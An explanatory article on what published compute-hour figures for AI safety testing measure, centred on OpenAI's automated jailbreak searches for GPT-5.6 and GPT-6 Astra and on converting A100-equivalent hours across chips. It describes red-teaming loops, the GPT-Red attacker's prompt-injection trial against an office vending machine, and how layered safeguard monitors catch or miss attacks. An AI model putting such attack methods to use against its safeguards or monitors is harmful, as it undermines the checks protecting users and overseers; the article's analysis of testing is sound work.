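# Compute-hours of AI safety testing: what they measure and how the claims can be checked

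## Testing-effort figures and how they are reported

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety before release, and they sometimes publish how much testing they did. They may report the number of weeks, the number of outside experts, or the amount of computing used. For example, when OpenAI released a new family of models in July 2026, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company had dedicated "over 700,000 A100e GPU hours to automatically find universal jailbreaks".

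A GPU-hour is one hour of one accelerator chip's time, whether the chip is busy or idle. An A100e hour (the "e" stands for equivalent) is time on any chip, restated as hours on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. The reporting company chooses the conversion. A thousand A100s running day and night for a month would supply about 720,000 such hours, so the sentence describes a large automated search for one kind of failure. If the number is right, OpenAI used a lot of computing to attack its own product. The number alone doesn't show whether the search covered the right places, or how safe the models were when it ended.

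### System cards and red-teaming

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for flagship models, specialist models and image generators. The text of a card can change after launch. OpenAI added a passage to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it on three later dates that month, once to correct benchmark values. A figure cited from a card therefore needs the date of the version it came from.

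A card also includes only selected information. OpenAI describes its public account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards as a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The internal report went to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether the protections are good enough for release.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. In manual red-teaming, people carry out the attacks. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the journalist Kumari describes testers who use role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning, and reports that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine manual and automated testing. In automated red-teaming, software generates the attacks. Typically, an attacker model writes an attack, the model being tested (the target) responds,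 and a grader model scores the response. The attacker model then uses the score to try again.

OpenAI names three kinds of automated method for GPT-5.6. Optimisation-based search repeatedly changes an attack to raise its score. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker by rewarding it for successes. Test-time search leaves the attacker unchanged but uses more computing on each problem, through more tries or longer reasoning. Human and automated work are not fully separate, since the outside firms OpenAI hired for the same release used both.

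A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer's policy forbids. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI cares most about universal jailbreaks because, it says, serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Finding a new jailbreak for every step takes an attacker far more work than reusing one throughout.

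OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it does not claim to have removed them. Its stated aim is to make finding one take an attacker considerable time and effort, which partly explains why the company reports testing effort. But the published number counts the developer's hours, and an attacker with a better idea may need very few.

### Testing the protection and testing the model

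"Safeguards" refers to all the layers of protection against misuse. In outline, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, is trained to refuse certain requests. While it generates an answer, small classifiers monitor its internal activations, and if these suggest harmful content, the system pauses the output until a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also scans conversations for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and passes what it flags to a "safety reasoner", a second model that sorts responses by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. Through account enforcement, OpenAI can also review, restrict or ban a user whose activity looks dangerous over time.

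No single layer catches everything. On test sets that OpenAI built to be difficult, the monitoring system as a whole caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology examples and 80.6 per cent of high-risk cybersecurity examples. Layering helps because an attack has to get past every layer, so a jailbreak result means little unless the reader knows which layers were switched on. OpenAI publishes some jailbreak scores for the model without its production safeguards, and says that these measure one layer. The 700,000 hours come from a different exercise, in which OpenAI attacked the model and its safeguards together.

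Both exercises test whether someone can break the protection. A dangerous-capability test measures what the model could do for someone who had already broken it, or what it might do unprompted. The tester wants the model to perform as well as it can, and draws out its full ability with tools, prompts, retries and longer runs, a process called elicitation. The two kinds of test are linked in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, because a model's capability level, High or Critical, determines how strong its safeguards must be. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity and rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

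Capability tests also use computing time, but the hours measure computing that the model under test uses to complete a task, not computing spent on attacks. In PostTrainBench Lite, one of the tests in both cards, the model under test gets a small open-source model, one Nvidia H100 chip and five hours to improve the small model. There are twelve combinations of small model and benchmark, so a single pass takes up to 60 H100-hours.

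An hours figure can also be evidence of danger rather than safety. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used web browser without human guidance, and it produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The version it attacked turned out to lack some production protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. A shorter time in such a test is more worrying, while a longer search for jailbreaks that finds none is more reassuring. "Hours of safety testing" is therefore close to uninterpretable unless the kind of test is stated.

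### Published figures

The GPT-5.6 figures in the table below come from OpenAI, and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from the card OpenAI published two months later. This section does not cover the test results.

| Developer and model | Date of card | Figure | Unit | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | Over 700,000 | A100e GPU-hours | Automated search for universal jailbreaks |
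| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | Four private firms, over a month | Organisations and calendar time | Outside search for universal jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | "Several" | Rounds of testing with the UK AI Security Institute | Finding and fixing jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | About 200,000 (estimate) | A100e GPU-hours | One measured portion of automated red-teaming |
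| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Four private firms, no duration given | Organisations | Outside jailbreak testing |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | More than 54,000 | Simulated internal coding tasks | Measuring how often the model misbehaves |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 25 specialists, two days | People and days | Planning for biological and chemical risks |

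These seven figures come from one company over two months, and hardly any two share a unit. A calendar month of testing could involve one tester or fifty. OpenAI gives the number of firms but not how many people they assigned or how many hours those people worked, and a "round" with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no stated length. The workshop is the only row that allows even a rough estimate of human labour, at most 50 person-days, and it was for planning the tests rather than running them. The count of 54,000 tasks is exact enough, but a task might be a two-minute edit or an afternoon's work.

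OpenAI describes the later of the two GPU-hour figures as a partial count, so the fall from 700,000 to 200,000 does not show that it tested Astra less. OpenAI had already claimed the earlier figure, over 700,000 hours, in the card for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, where it promised to go on testing during the preview. The July card gives the same number. Either little automated searching took place between the two cards, or OpenAI did not update the total because "over 700,000" was still accurate.

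Outside assessors have not settled on a unit either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies. The risk assessment section had six indicators, covering dangerous-capability evaluations, the elicitation behind them, trials of how much a model helps human users, independent review, external testing before release, and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Judging by their titles, none measures how much testing a company did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in that section, and the institute attributed OpenAI's strength to the breadth of its evaluations and the variety of its outside testers.

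### Testing time since the 2025 report

The best-known public dispute about testing effort concerned calendar time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with its newest models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which summarised the report, said testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models. Former employees were not persuaded and accused the company of cutting corners.

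The complaint and the reply used different measures, and both could be true. A company that automates its attacks can run more of them in a week than people could in months, and a GPU-hour figure records this kind of effort. It is less clear whether machine hours make up for lost weeks. People need time to learn how a system behaves. OpenAI says it rehires the same red-teaming firms partly because they build up knowledge of its policies and safeguards from one launch to the next. Fixing problems and testing the fixes also take time.

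For GPT-5.6, the window was longer than the one in the 2025 report. The four private firms had access from June 3, and OpenAI published the full card 36 days later, on July 9. That is well over a week and well under six months, but the comparison is loose because the 36 days apply to jailbreak testing by hired firms, while the 2025 complaint was about safety evaluation more generally. OpenAI's account of the firms' work on Astra includes no dates.

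OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stricter safety requirements were slowing the company's releases and that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. This suggests that the pressure of 2025 has eased somewhat, at least at OpenAI and by its own account, but the statement is about the pace of releases and doesn't show how many days a tester gets. Describing testing as a single window before launch is also becoming less accurate, because OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to the public, and it continues automated red-teaming after release.

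### Effort, coverage and risk

OpenAI listed the 700,000 hours among the six most important things to know about GPT-5.6, directly after claiming that its safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release. The figure serves as evidence of diligence and as a favourable comparison with the past, although OpenAI gave no earlier total alongside it for readers to check the comparison against. A company can also disclose the amount of effort without teaching anyone how to attack the model, which disclosing the details of the tests might do.

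Regulators are presumably part of the audience for these figures. The Future of Life Institute observed that several developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and truly independent audits. Developers can easily show an official a large round number, but the official will find it harder to decide what to do with it.

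Effort figures measure what went into the testing. They don't measure coverage, which is the kinds of attack, forbidden requests, conversation lengths and parts of the product that the testers reached. They are even less direct a measure of risk, which depends on the weaknesses that remain after the fixes, who might find them, and how much harm would follow.

More testing effort doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of failure. Kumari reports an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a user slowly builds up a romance scam by pretending to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each question looks harmless, and the purpose is clear only from the whole conversation. A tester could run single-question tests for any number of GPU-hours and never find this failure. A long search doesn't guarantee low risk either. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found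 universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of the institute's own testing.

The effort figure is still useful because readers need it to interpret the result. "We found no jailbreak" is a weak claim after an afternoon of testing and a much stronger one after a long and varied search. But hours are an imprecise measure of thoroughness, because a less effective attacker model takes more hours to find the same failures. OpenAI writes that newer attackers such as GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model, test more effectively with a given amount of compute. A rise in hours from one release to the next may therefore reflect a more thorough search or a less efficient one.

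Developers can also report evidence about risk without saying how much testing produced it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi highlighted OpenAI's admission that its tests had found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, which led the company to adjust what the models refuse. A user deciding how far to trust those models learns more from that admission than from the number of hours spent testing.

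## Establishing what a figure counted

A developer's published total of GPU-hours depends on its accounting boundary, the rule for which activities, models and dates are counted. Changing the boundary can multiply the total several times without any additional testing, so a reader needs to find the boundary before converting the number or comparing it with another. In practice, this means reading a paragraph or two of a system card closely and noting what the company left out.

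### Six questions in order

1. Which activity used the hours? Searching for new jailbreaks, replaying old ones, measuring dangerous capabilities and training an attacker model all take GPU time, and a company could describe any of them as safety testing.
2. Which models' computing does the total include? Besides the target, attacker and grader, a campaign may run helper models for side tasks. Training the attacker may have cost more than running it.
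3. Which version of the target did the testers attack, and with which safeguards switched on? Companies keep changing both until release, and often afterwards.
4. Which risk domains did the testing address? A search for cybersecurity jailbreaks may never touch biology.
5. When did the testing start and stop? The end date matters most, because the testing cannot have covered any change the company made after it.
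6. Did the company meter the hours or estimate them? A metered figure comes from adding up chip time in the records of the computing cluster. An estimate might come from multiplying the number of attacks by an average cost, and then the reader needs to know the method and the margin of error.

### One campaign, three totals

In this invented example, a company trains an attacker model and uses it to search for jailbreaks in a new model, the target, while a grader scores the target's answers. After some weeks, the company finds a serious jailbreak. It fixes its safeguards and runs a shorter search on the fixed version. The table gives the compute used for each part in A100-equivalent hours.

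| Work in the invented campaign | Before the fix | After the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target answering attacks | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Attacker writing attacks | 120,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Grader scoring answers | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Training the attacker | 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| All work | 540,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |

The company could honestly publish any of three totals. It would report 100,000 hours if it counted only the target's computing, 300,000 if it counted every model that ran during the two searches, and 600,000 if it also counted the attacker's training.

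I would not call any of these the correct total.

The target-only figure comes closest to measuring how much attacking the target went through, and compute wasted by the attacker doesn't inflate it. The widest figure is the best guide to what the company spent. Readers can be misled when they mistake one figure for another, or when the company changes what it counts between releases.

### The GPT-5.6 campaign

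OpenAI is fairly clear that its 700,000 hours went to searching for universal jailbreaks, although it doesn't split the total among its automated methods. It is less clear whether the total includes follow-up tests, in which OpenAI ran the jailbreaks it had found on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, to see whether they worked across many tasks and whether they made the model less capable. These runs take a lot of compute, because an attacker may have to get past the safeguards through hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI describes the hours as spent on "discovery techniques", which suggests that the total excludes the benchmark runs, but the wording is ambiguous.

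The benchmark results are for the campaign's best jailbreak. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak, against 83.6 per cent for Sol without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks in the initial campaign. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack's success rate fell to 0 per cent.

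OpenAI doesn't directly answer the second question, which computing the total includes. It lists reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker, among the methods that make up the total, so the total probably includes at least some attacker training. The reader can't tell whether it also includes the time spent running the attackers or the graders. It is also unclear whether the total counts the safety reasoner, a safeguard model that has to run during an attack on the complete system.

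It is also unclear which model OpenAI attacked. OpenAI writes that it attacked "our model and safeguards", in the singular, but GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol, Terra and Luna share the topical classifier and the safety reasoner. Only Sol and Terra have the classifiers that read internal activations, and OpenAI trained and tuned those separately for each model. *GPT-5.6*, thezvi's review of the system card, quotes OpenAI confirming that exact safeguard configurations varied across the family. The CyberGym comparison uses Sol, so Sol presumably received a good share of the attacks. A business that uses Luna because it is cheaper can't tell whether any of the 700,000 hours were spent testing that model.

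OpenAI reports results from this search only for cybersecurity. The same monitoring design also protects against biological and chemical misuse, and the private firms OpenAI hired worked to criteria for both biology and cybersecurity. The automated search may also have covered both domains, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did, and it doesn't give the hours for each domain.

The campaign's dates can be partly worked out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on June 26, already contains the hours figure and the fall from 10.0 per cent to 0, so at least 700,000 hours came before that date. The July card and OpenAI's web version with the additions of August 3 give the same account of the campaign. OpenAI has put no number on the automated searching it did after June 26. The start date is missing, and the closest thing to a duration is in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews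 GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026), which quotes the company as having spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses and hardening the system.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it metered the hours. "Over 700,000" looks like a larger number rounded down, and that number could have come from cluster records or an estimate.

### The GPT-6 Astra campaign

Two months later OpenAI described its automated work on Astra in more detail. It replayed known jailbreaks against the new model (regression testing), tried adaptations and systematic variations of established attacks, and searched for new methods. The estimated 200,000 hours cover "one measured portion" of its automated red-teaming, and OpenAI doesn't say which portion.

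That omission matters because the exercises had different results. Neither the replayed cyber jailbreaks nor the systematic variations produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The search for new methods did find jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. If the 200,000 hours covered only replays, they were spent checking that known jailbreaks were still blocked. Hours spent searching for unknown jailbreaks would be much stronger evidence of effort.

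This time OpenAI says which models it counted. The estimate covers only inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training it) by the model under test. It excludes the attacker and helper models and, taken literally, also the safety reasoner and the compute used to train any attacker. This is the narrowest of the three boundaries in the invented campaign, and it is applied to only part of the work.

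The testers attacked Astra together with its safeguards. In much of the internal work they could see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI doesn't identify the snapshot of the model they attacked. On September 22, OpenAI added an appendix to the same card on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it gave the safeguards it had built for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The 200,000 hours cover only Astra and its safeguards, so citing them as testing of "GPT-6" wrongly implies that they also cover Sol and Luna.

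OpenAI says the automated testing covered both cyber and biological safeguards, but it does not divide the hours between them or give dates. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI wrote that it was performing a new wave of red-teaming with its latest attackers. So some of the work was still going on two days before the card came out, which may be one reason the card gives only a partial count.

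The phrases "one measured portion" and "an estimated 200,000" seem slightly inconsistent. OpenAI may have recorded how much text Astra processed and calculated the hours from that, but it doesn't explain its method or give a margin of error.

### From 700,000 to 200,000

As a partial count, the Astra figure can't show that OpenAI tested less, although it is about 71 per cent lower than the GPT-5.6 figure. A little algebra shows how widely the full total could vary. Let *p* be the share of all the target inference in Astra's automated red-teaming that fell within the measured portion. Let *r* be the number of hours that attacker and helper models used for each hour of target inference. Leaving aside the training of attackers, the whole campaign then took

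200,000 × (1 + *r*) / *p* hours.

The result reaches 700,000 when (1 + *r*) / *p* equals 3.5, for instance if the measured portion was half of the target inference and the other models used 0.75 hours for each hour of the target's. In the invented campaign, the attacker and grader together used twice as many hours as the target. At that ratio, Astra's total would exceed 700,000 if the measured portion were under about 86 per cent. But if OpenAI measured nearly all of the work and its attackers used little compute, the total could be below 300,000.

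The GPT-5.6 figure may also cover only the target's inference. If so, the comparable figure for Astra is 200,000 divided by *p*, the measured share of the target inference, and it reaches 700,000 only if *p* was about 29 per cent or less. The activities may differ as well, since the GPT-5.6 hours went to discovering universal jailbreaks, while some of the Astra hours may have gone to replaying old ones. The numbers also wouldn't support a claim that the company had tested Astra more.

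### GPT-Red and the cost of a better attacker

Two totals that count the same things could still mislead if a newer attacker, such as GPT-Red, does more with each hour. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained this attacker by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defender models learned at the same time. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing a genuine failure and the defenders for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

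GPT-Red's training concentrated on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In one trial, OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the live machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. The trial also illustrates the question about versions, because most of the computing in such an exercise goes into attacking the copy.

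The evidence that GPT-Red does more per hour is weaker than the evidence that it is a strong attacker. On a copy of a published prompt-injection challenge, it succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, where human red-teamers succeeded in 13 per cent. Those success rates don't measure how much computing GPT-Red used. The closest test of efficiency involved ten scenarios in which the attacker tried to make a coding agent leak sensitive data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 prompted to act as the attacker, and used fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Ten scenarios are a small sample, and leaking data through a planted instruction is a different failure from a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's August addition to the GPT-5.6 card described GPT-Red as particularly strong at prompt injection. Such attackers plausibly save computing in jailbreak searches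 too, but OpenAI has published no ratio for adjusting the hours.

The saving also depends on compute used earlier to train GPT-Red, which OpenAI did "at the compute scale of some of our largest post-training runs". Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The Astra figure excludes the compute used to train GPT-Red. The GPT-5.6 figure probably does too, since 700,000 hours would be modest for one of OpenAI's largest runs and OpenAI doesn't mention GPT-Red in its account of the jailbreak search, but the card doesn't rule out that the training was counted.

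A company can use the same trained attacker to test several releases, so if it counts the training hours, it has to decide how to assign them. Suppose the invented company reused its attacker on a second model and repeated exactly the same searches. If it assigned all the training to the first release, its widest total would fall from 600,000 hours for the first model to 300,000 for the second. It could instead split the training evenly between the two releases and report 450,000 hours for each. Either method is defensible as long as the company states which one it used.

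Running GPT-Red doesn't always count as testing, either. OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and used earlier versions the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3. This training made the models more robust, and a company could reasonably record the GPT-Red hours under training, safety or both, although recording them under both would count them twice.

### Finding faults and testing the finished system

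A company tests during development to find and fix faults, and it tests the finished system to learn how well the version it will release holds up. The same attacker and computers can do both jobs, and a single total of hours doesn't show how the company divided them. The total may include hours spent before a fix, which don't count as testing of the fixed version.

In the invented campaign, 240,000 of the 300,000 hours of searching came before the fix. If the second search found nothing, the company would have a clean result from the remaining 60,000 hours, of which the target itself used 20,000. Saying that the released system had withstood 300,000 hours of attack would be wrong, because the first 240,000 were spent on an earlier version, which failed.

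Much of the GPT-5.6 campaign was development work in this sense. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had improved the safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks found through automated red-teaming. The 10.0 per cent result was measured before those mitigations and the 0 per cent result after them. The second result comes from retesting one known attack, so it shows only that the fix works against that attack. A fresh search of the strengthened system would show more, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours, if any, it spent on one before publishing the figure.

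After June 26, OpenAI kept revising its policies and safeguards in response to the private red-teaming firms' findings until the July launch. The monitoring system caught 71.6 per cent of high-risk cybersecurity prompts on OpenAI's test set in the preview card and 74.9 per cent in the July card, while its score on the model's answers fell from 81.0 to 79.8. Either the monitor or the test set had changed in under two weeks. At least 700,000 hours therefore went into attacking systems that differed, by an unknown amount, from the one the public received.

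Development hours are still informative about the released model. They lead to fixes, and the attacks they uncover can serve as regression tests for later versions, as they did for Astra. But a fix may stop the attack that prompted it and miss a similar one. For example, OpenAI mitigated the particular jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported in GPT-5.6, and the institute still expected to find similar ones. OpenAI was also still testing its latest mitigations for Astra against new and adapted attacks when it published the card, so the reader can't assign the 200,000 hours to the finished system.

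To test the finished system, a company would ideally freeze the model and safeguards, then attack them with methods not used to build them. A model trained against one attacker may have learned that attacker's usual methods. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user types the malicious instruction into the chat. It describes the test environments as held out, meaning kept out of training, but GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for Sol's training. For Astra, by contrast, half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had generated none of the training data. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cybersecurity prompts overall, compared with 59.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran those tests without the production safeguards. The comparison is also somewhat biased in Astra's favour, because OpenAI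 had instructed the attackers to write prompts that would defeat earlier models.

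## Converting the hours into comparable work

After working out what a figure counted, a reader still has to put it into units that mean the same thing at different companies and in different years. The A100-equivalent hour is meant to be such a unit, and the formula behind it is simple:

equivalent hours = hours on the chip used × (that chip's rate / the A100's rate)

The word "rate" is ambiguous because a chip has several rates, and later chips improved on the A100 by a different factor in each.

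### Arithmetic, number formats and memory

People usually compare AI chips by arithmetic speed, measured in TFLOP/s, or trillions of calculations per second. For 16-bit numbers, a common format for language models, NVIDIA lists the A100 at 312 TFLOP/s and its successor, the H100, at 989, about 3.2 times as many. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, rose less, from 2.04 to 3.35 terabytes per second, or about 1.6 times. One H100-hour is therefore worth about 3.2 A100-equivalent (A100e) hours by arithmetic speed and 1.6 by bandwidth.

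The conversion factor also depends on the number format, because a chip calculates faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 has an 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, which doubles its 16-bit speed and which the A100 lacks. A company that ran its models in FP8 on H100s and compared that speed with the A100's 16-bit speed would count each H100 hour as 6.3 A100e hours. But the A100 has an 8-bit format for whole numbers that also doubles its speed, and comparing 8-bit with 8-bit brings the factor back to 3.2.

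Bandwidth matters because a language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) out of memory. The chip does about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte. But an A100 can do about 153 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. If it serves only one conversation, it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory and uses less than 1 per cent of its arithmetic speed.

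Operators get round this by serving many conversations at once, so the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch. Arithmetic becomes the limit at around 153 simultaneous conversations on an A100 and about 295 on an H100, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than bandwidth. These figures are optimistic because the chip must also read each conversation's stored history, which conversations generally can't share. Long attacks with many turns therefore tend to stay limited by bandwidth.

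Reading a prompt depends mostly on a chip's arithmetic speed, because the chip can process thousands of prompt tokens in one pass. Training also depends mostly on arithmetic, unlike generating text. A jailbreak campaign that trains attackers, reads long prompts and generates long answers mixes both kinds of work, so no single conversion factor is right for all of it.

OpenAI gives the 700,000 figure twice in the GPT-5.6 card, in the introduction and in the account of automated red-teaming. Neither passage defines an A100e hour or names the chips used. The best guess is that the conversion is based on 16-bit arithmetic speed, because that is the rate people quote most often.

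### The same hours on other chips

The table below converts 700,000 A100e hours into hours on five other chips. The last column assumes that the newer chip ran in FP8 and that the company compared it with the A100's 16-bit speed.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-hours by 16-bit arithmetic | Chip-hours by bandwidth | Chip-hours by FP8 against 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
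| Nvidia A100 (80GB) | 312 | 2.04 | 700,000 | 700,000 | No FP8 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 989 | 3.35 | 221,000 | 426,000 | 110,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 97,000 | 178,000 | 49,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 22 | 55,000 | 65,000 | 12,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1.64 | 238,000 | 871,000 | 238,000 |
| Google TPU7x | 2,307 | 7.38 | 95,000 | 193,000 | 47,000 |

The arithmetic speeds for the B200 and Rubin come from NVIDIA's page on its eight-chip servers, and the B200's bandwidth is an eighth of the server total in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026). The Google values come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, which warns that memory can still be a bottleneck on that chip.

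For the H100 alone, the result ranges from 110,000 to 426,000 hours. The TPU v6e does arithmetic 2.9 times as fast as an A100 but reads memory about 20 per cent more slowly, so whether a v6e hour counts for more or less than an A100 hour depends on the work.

These conversions can go wrong if they mix peak speeds with and without sparsity. With sparsity, Nvidia's chips skip some calculations in a model whose parameters contain zeros in a fixed pattern, which doubles the peak speed. Nvidia's current H100 page lists only the doubled figure for 16-bit arithmetic, 1,979 TFLOP/s, marked with an asterisk. In an early H100 data sheet, NVIDIA (2024) explained that the asterisk means speeds are half as high without sparsity. Comparing 1,979 with the A100's 312, which excludes sparsity, would wrongly cut the H100 total from 221,000 hours to 110,000.

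Chips with the same name can also differ in bandwidth. That early sheet covers two H100s, the SXM version for dense servers and a PCIe card for ordinary ones. The card's bandwidth is only 2 TB/s, slightly below the 80GB A100's, so by bandwidth the 700,000 hours would become 714,000 on H100 cards. The reference chip, the A100, also has a 40GB version, which NVIDIA's *A100 Datasheet* lists at 1.555 TB/s. Using that version as the standard lowers the table's bandwidth figure for the H100 from 426,000 hours to 325,000. When NVIDIA introduced the H100, it claimed nearly twice the bandwidth of the previous generation. That claim fits a comparison with the 40GB A100, but the increase over the 80GB version was about 47 per cent.

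Instead of using data sheets, a company could convert the hours by timing the same job on both chips. This is the best method if the job resembles the testing, but the result can vary widely with the choice of job. Nvidia advertises the H100 as up to 4 times as fast as the A100 at training GPT-3, up to 5 times as fast at running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and up to 30 times as fast at running a model with 530 billion parameters. At a factor of 30, the 700,000 hours would shrink to about 23,000 H100-hours. The 30-fold figure is a projection in which the H100s have a faster network between them and handle very short exchanges, with 128 tokens in and 20 out, that few safety tests resemble.

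### When the chips change and the tests don't

Converting to equivalent hours should cancel out the effect of new hardware, but converting by arithmetic speed doesn't do this for work limited by memory bandwidth. Suppose a company's tests take 100,000 hours on H100s, bandwidth limits their speed throughout, and the company converts the hours by 16-bit arithmetic speed. It would report about 317,000 A100e hours. The same tests would take about 15,000 hours on Rubin chips, and the company would report 195,000 A100e hours. On TPU v6e chips, it would report 602,000. The tests would actually take about 164,000 hours on A100s.

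The reported effort could therefore fall by 38 per cent or nearly double because the company bought different chips. A reader comparing two releases could not tell unless the company named the hardware. This and the different accounting boundaries are reasons not to make much of the difference between OpenAI's 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6 and 200,000 for GPT-6 Astra. A company can easily run one campaign on older machines and the next on newer ones, even though two months is a short time to replace a fleet of chips.

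### Total operations and utilisation

Counting calculations instead of hours removes the need for a reference chip:

total operations = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It differs from the "busy" percentage that a monitoring tool may display, because a chip can register as busy while it waits for data from memory.

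If OpenAI converted its hours using 16-bit arithmetic speeds, 700,000 hours at full utilisation is 700,000 × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion operations per second, or about 7.9 × 10²³ operations. No real workload reaches full utilisation. The peak speed is also slightly idealised, because NVIDIA calculates it at the chip's boost clock, a raised speed that a chip may not hold under continuous load. At 10 per cent utilisation, the campaign would have performed about 7.9 × 10²² operations.

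This calculation also depends on how OpenAI converted its hours to A100 equivalents. If it converted by bandwidth and the work ran on H100s, the chips' combined peak would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as much. Multiplying A100e hours by the A100's arithmetic speed is reliable only if the conversion was based on arithmetic speed too.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models include the same multiplication as one of two ways for a developer to estimate the computing used in training. The developer multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation. (The other way works from the model's design and the amount of data it processed.) The Commission's version has a clear advantage over A100e hours because the developer uses the peak speed of its own chips and has to supply a utilisation figure, whereas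 a total in A100e hours combines chips, time and speed into one number and leaves utilisation out.

The Commission needs the estimate because the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk once its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The GPT-5.6 jailbreak search would come to about 8 per cent of that threshold at full utilisation and less than 1 per cent at 10 per cent utilisation. The threshold applies to training, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

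Utilisation can be very low in safety testing. When a model under test calls a tool, such as a program that scans code, it has to wait for the result. Unless the company gives the chip other work, it sits idle during the wait, and that time still counts towards GPU-hours. Small batches also lower utilisation. A company could halve its GPU-hours by scheduling the same tests more efficiently, and its published effort would then look smaller.

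### Comparison with training runs

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours. The GPT-5.6 search used about a tenth as much computing as that training run when measured by 16-bit arithmetic, and about a fifth when measured by bandwidth. The arithmetic comparison is fairer for training. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took just over a tenth as many hours as the larger one, or a little over 210,000. OpenAI therefore used roughly as much computing on the search as it had used to train a small but capable model a year earlier.

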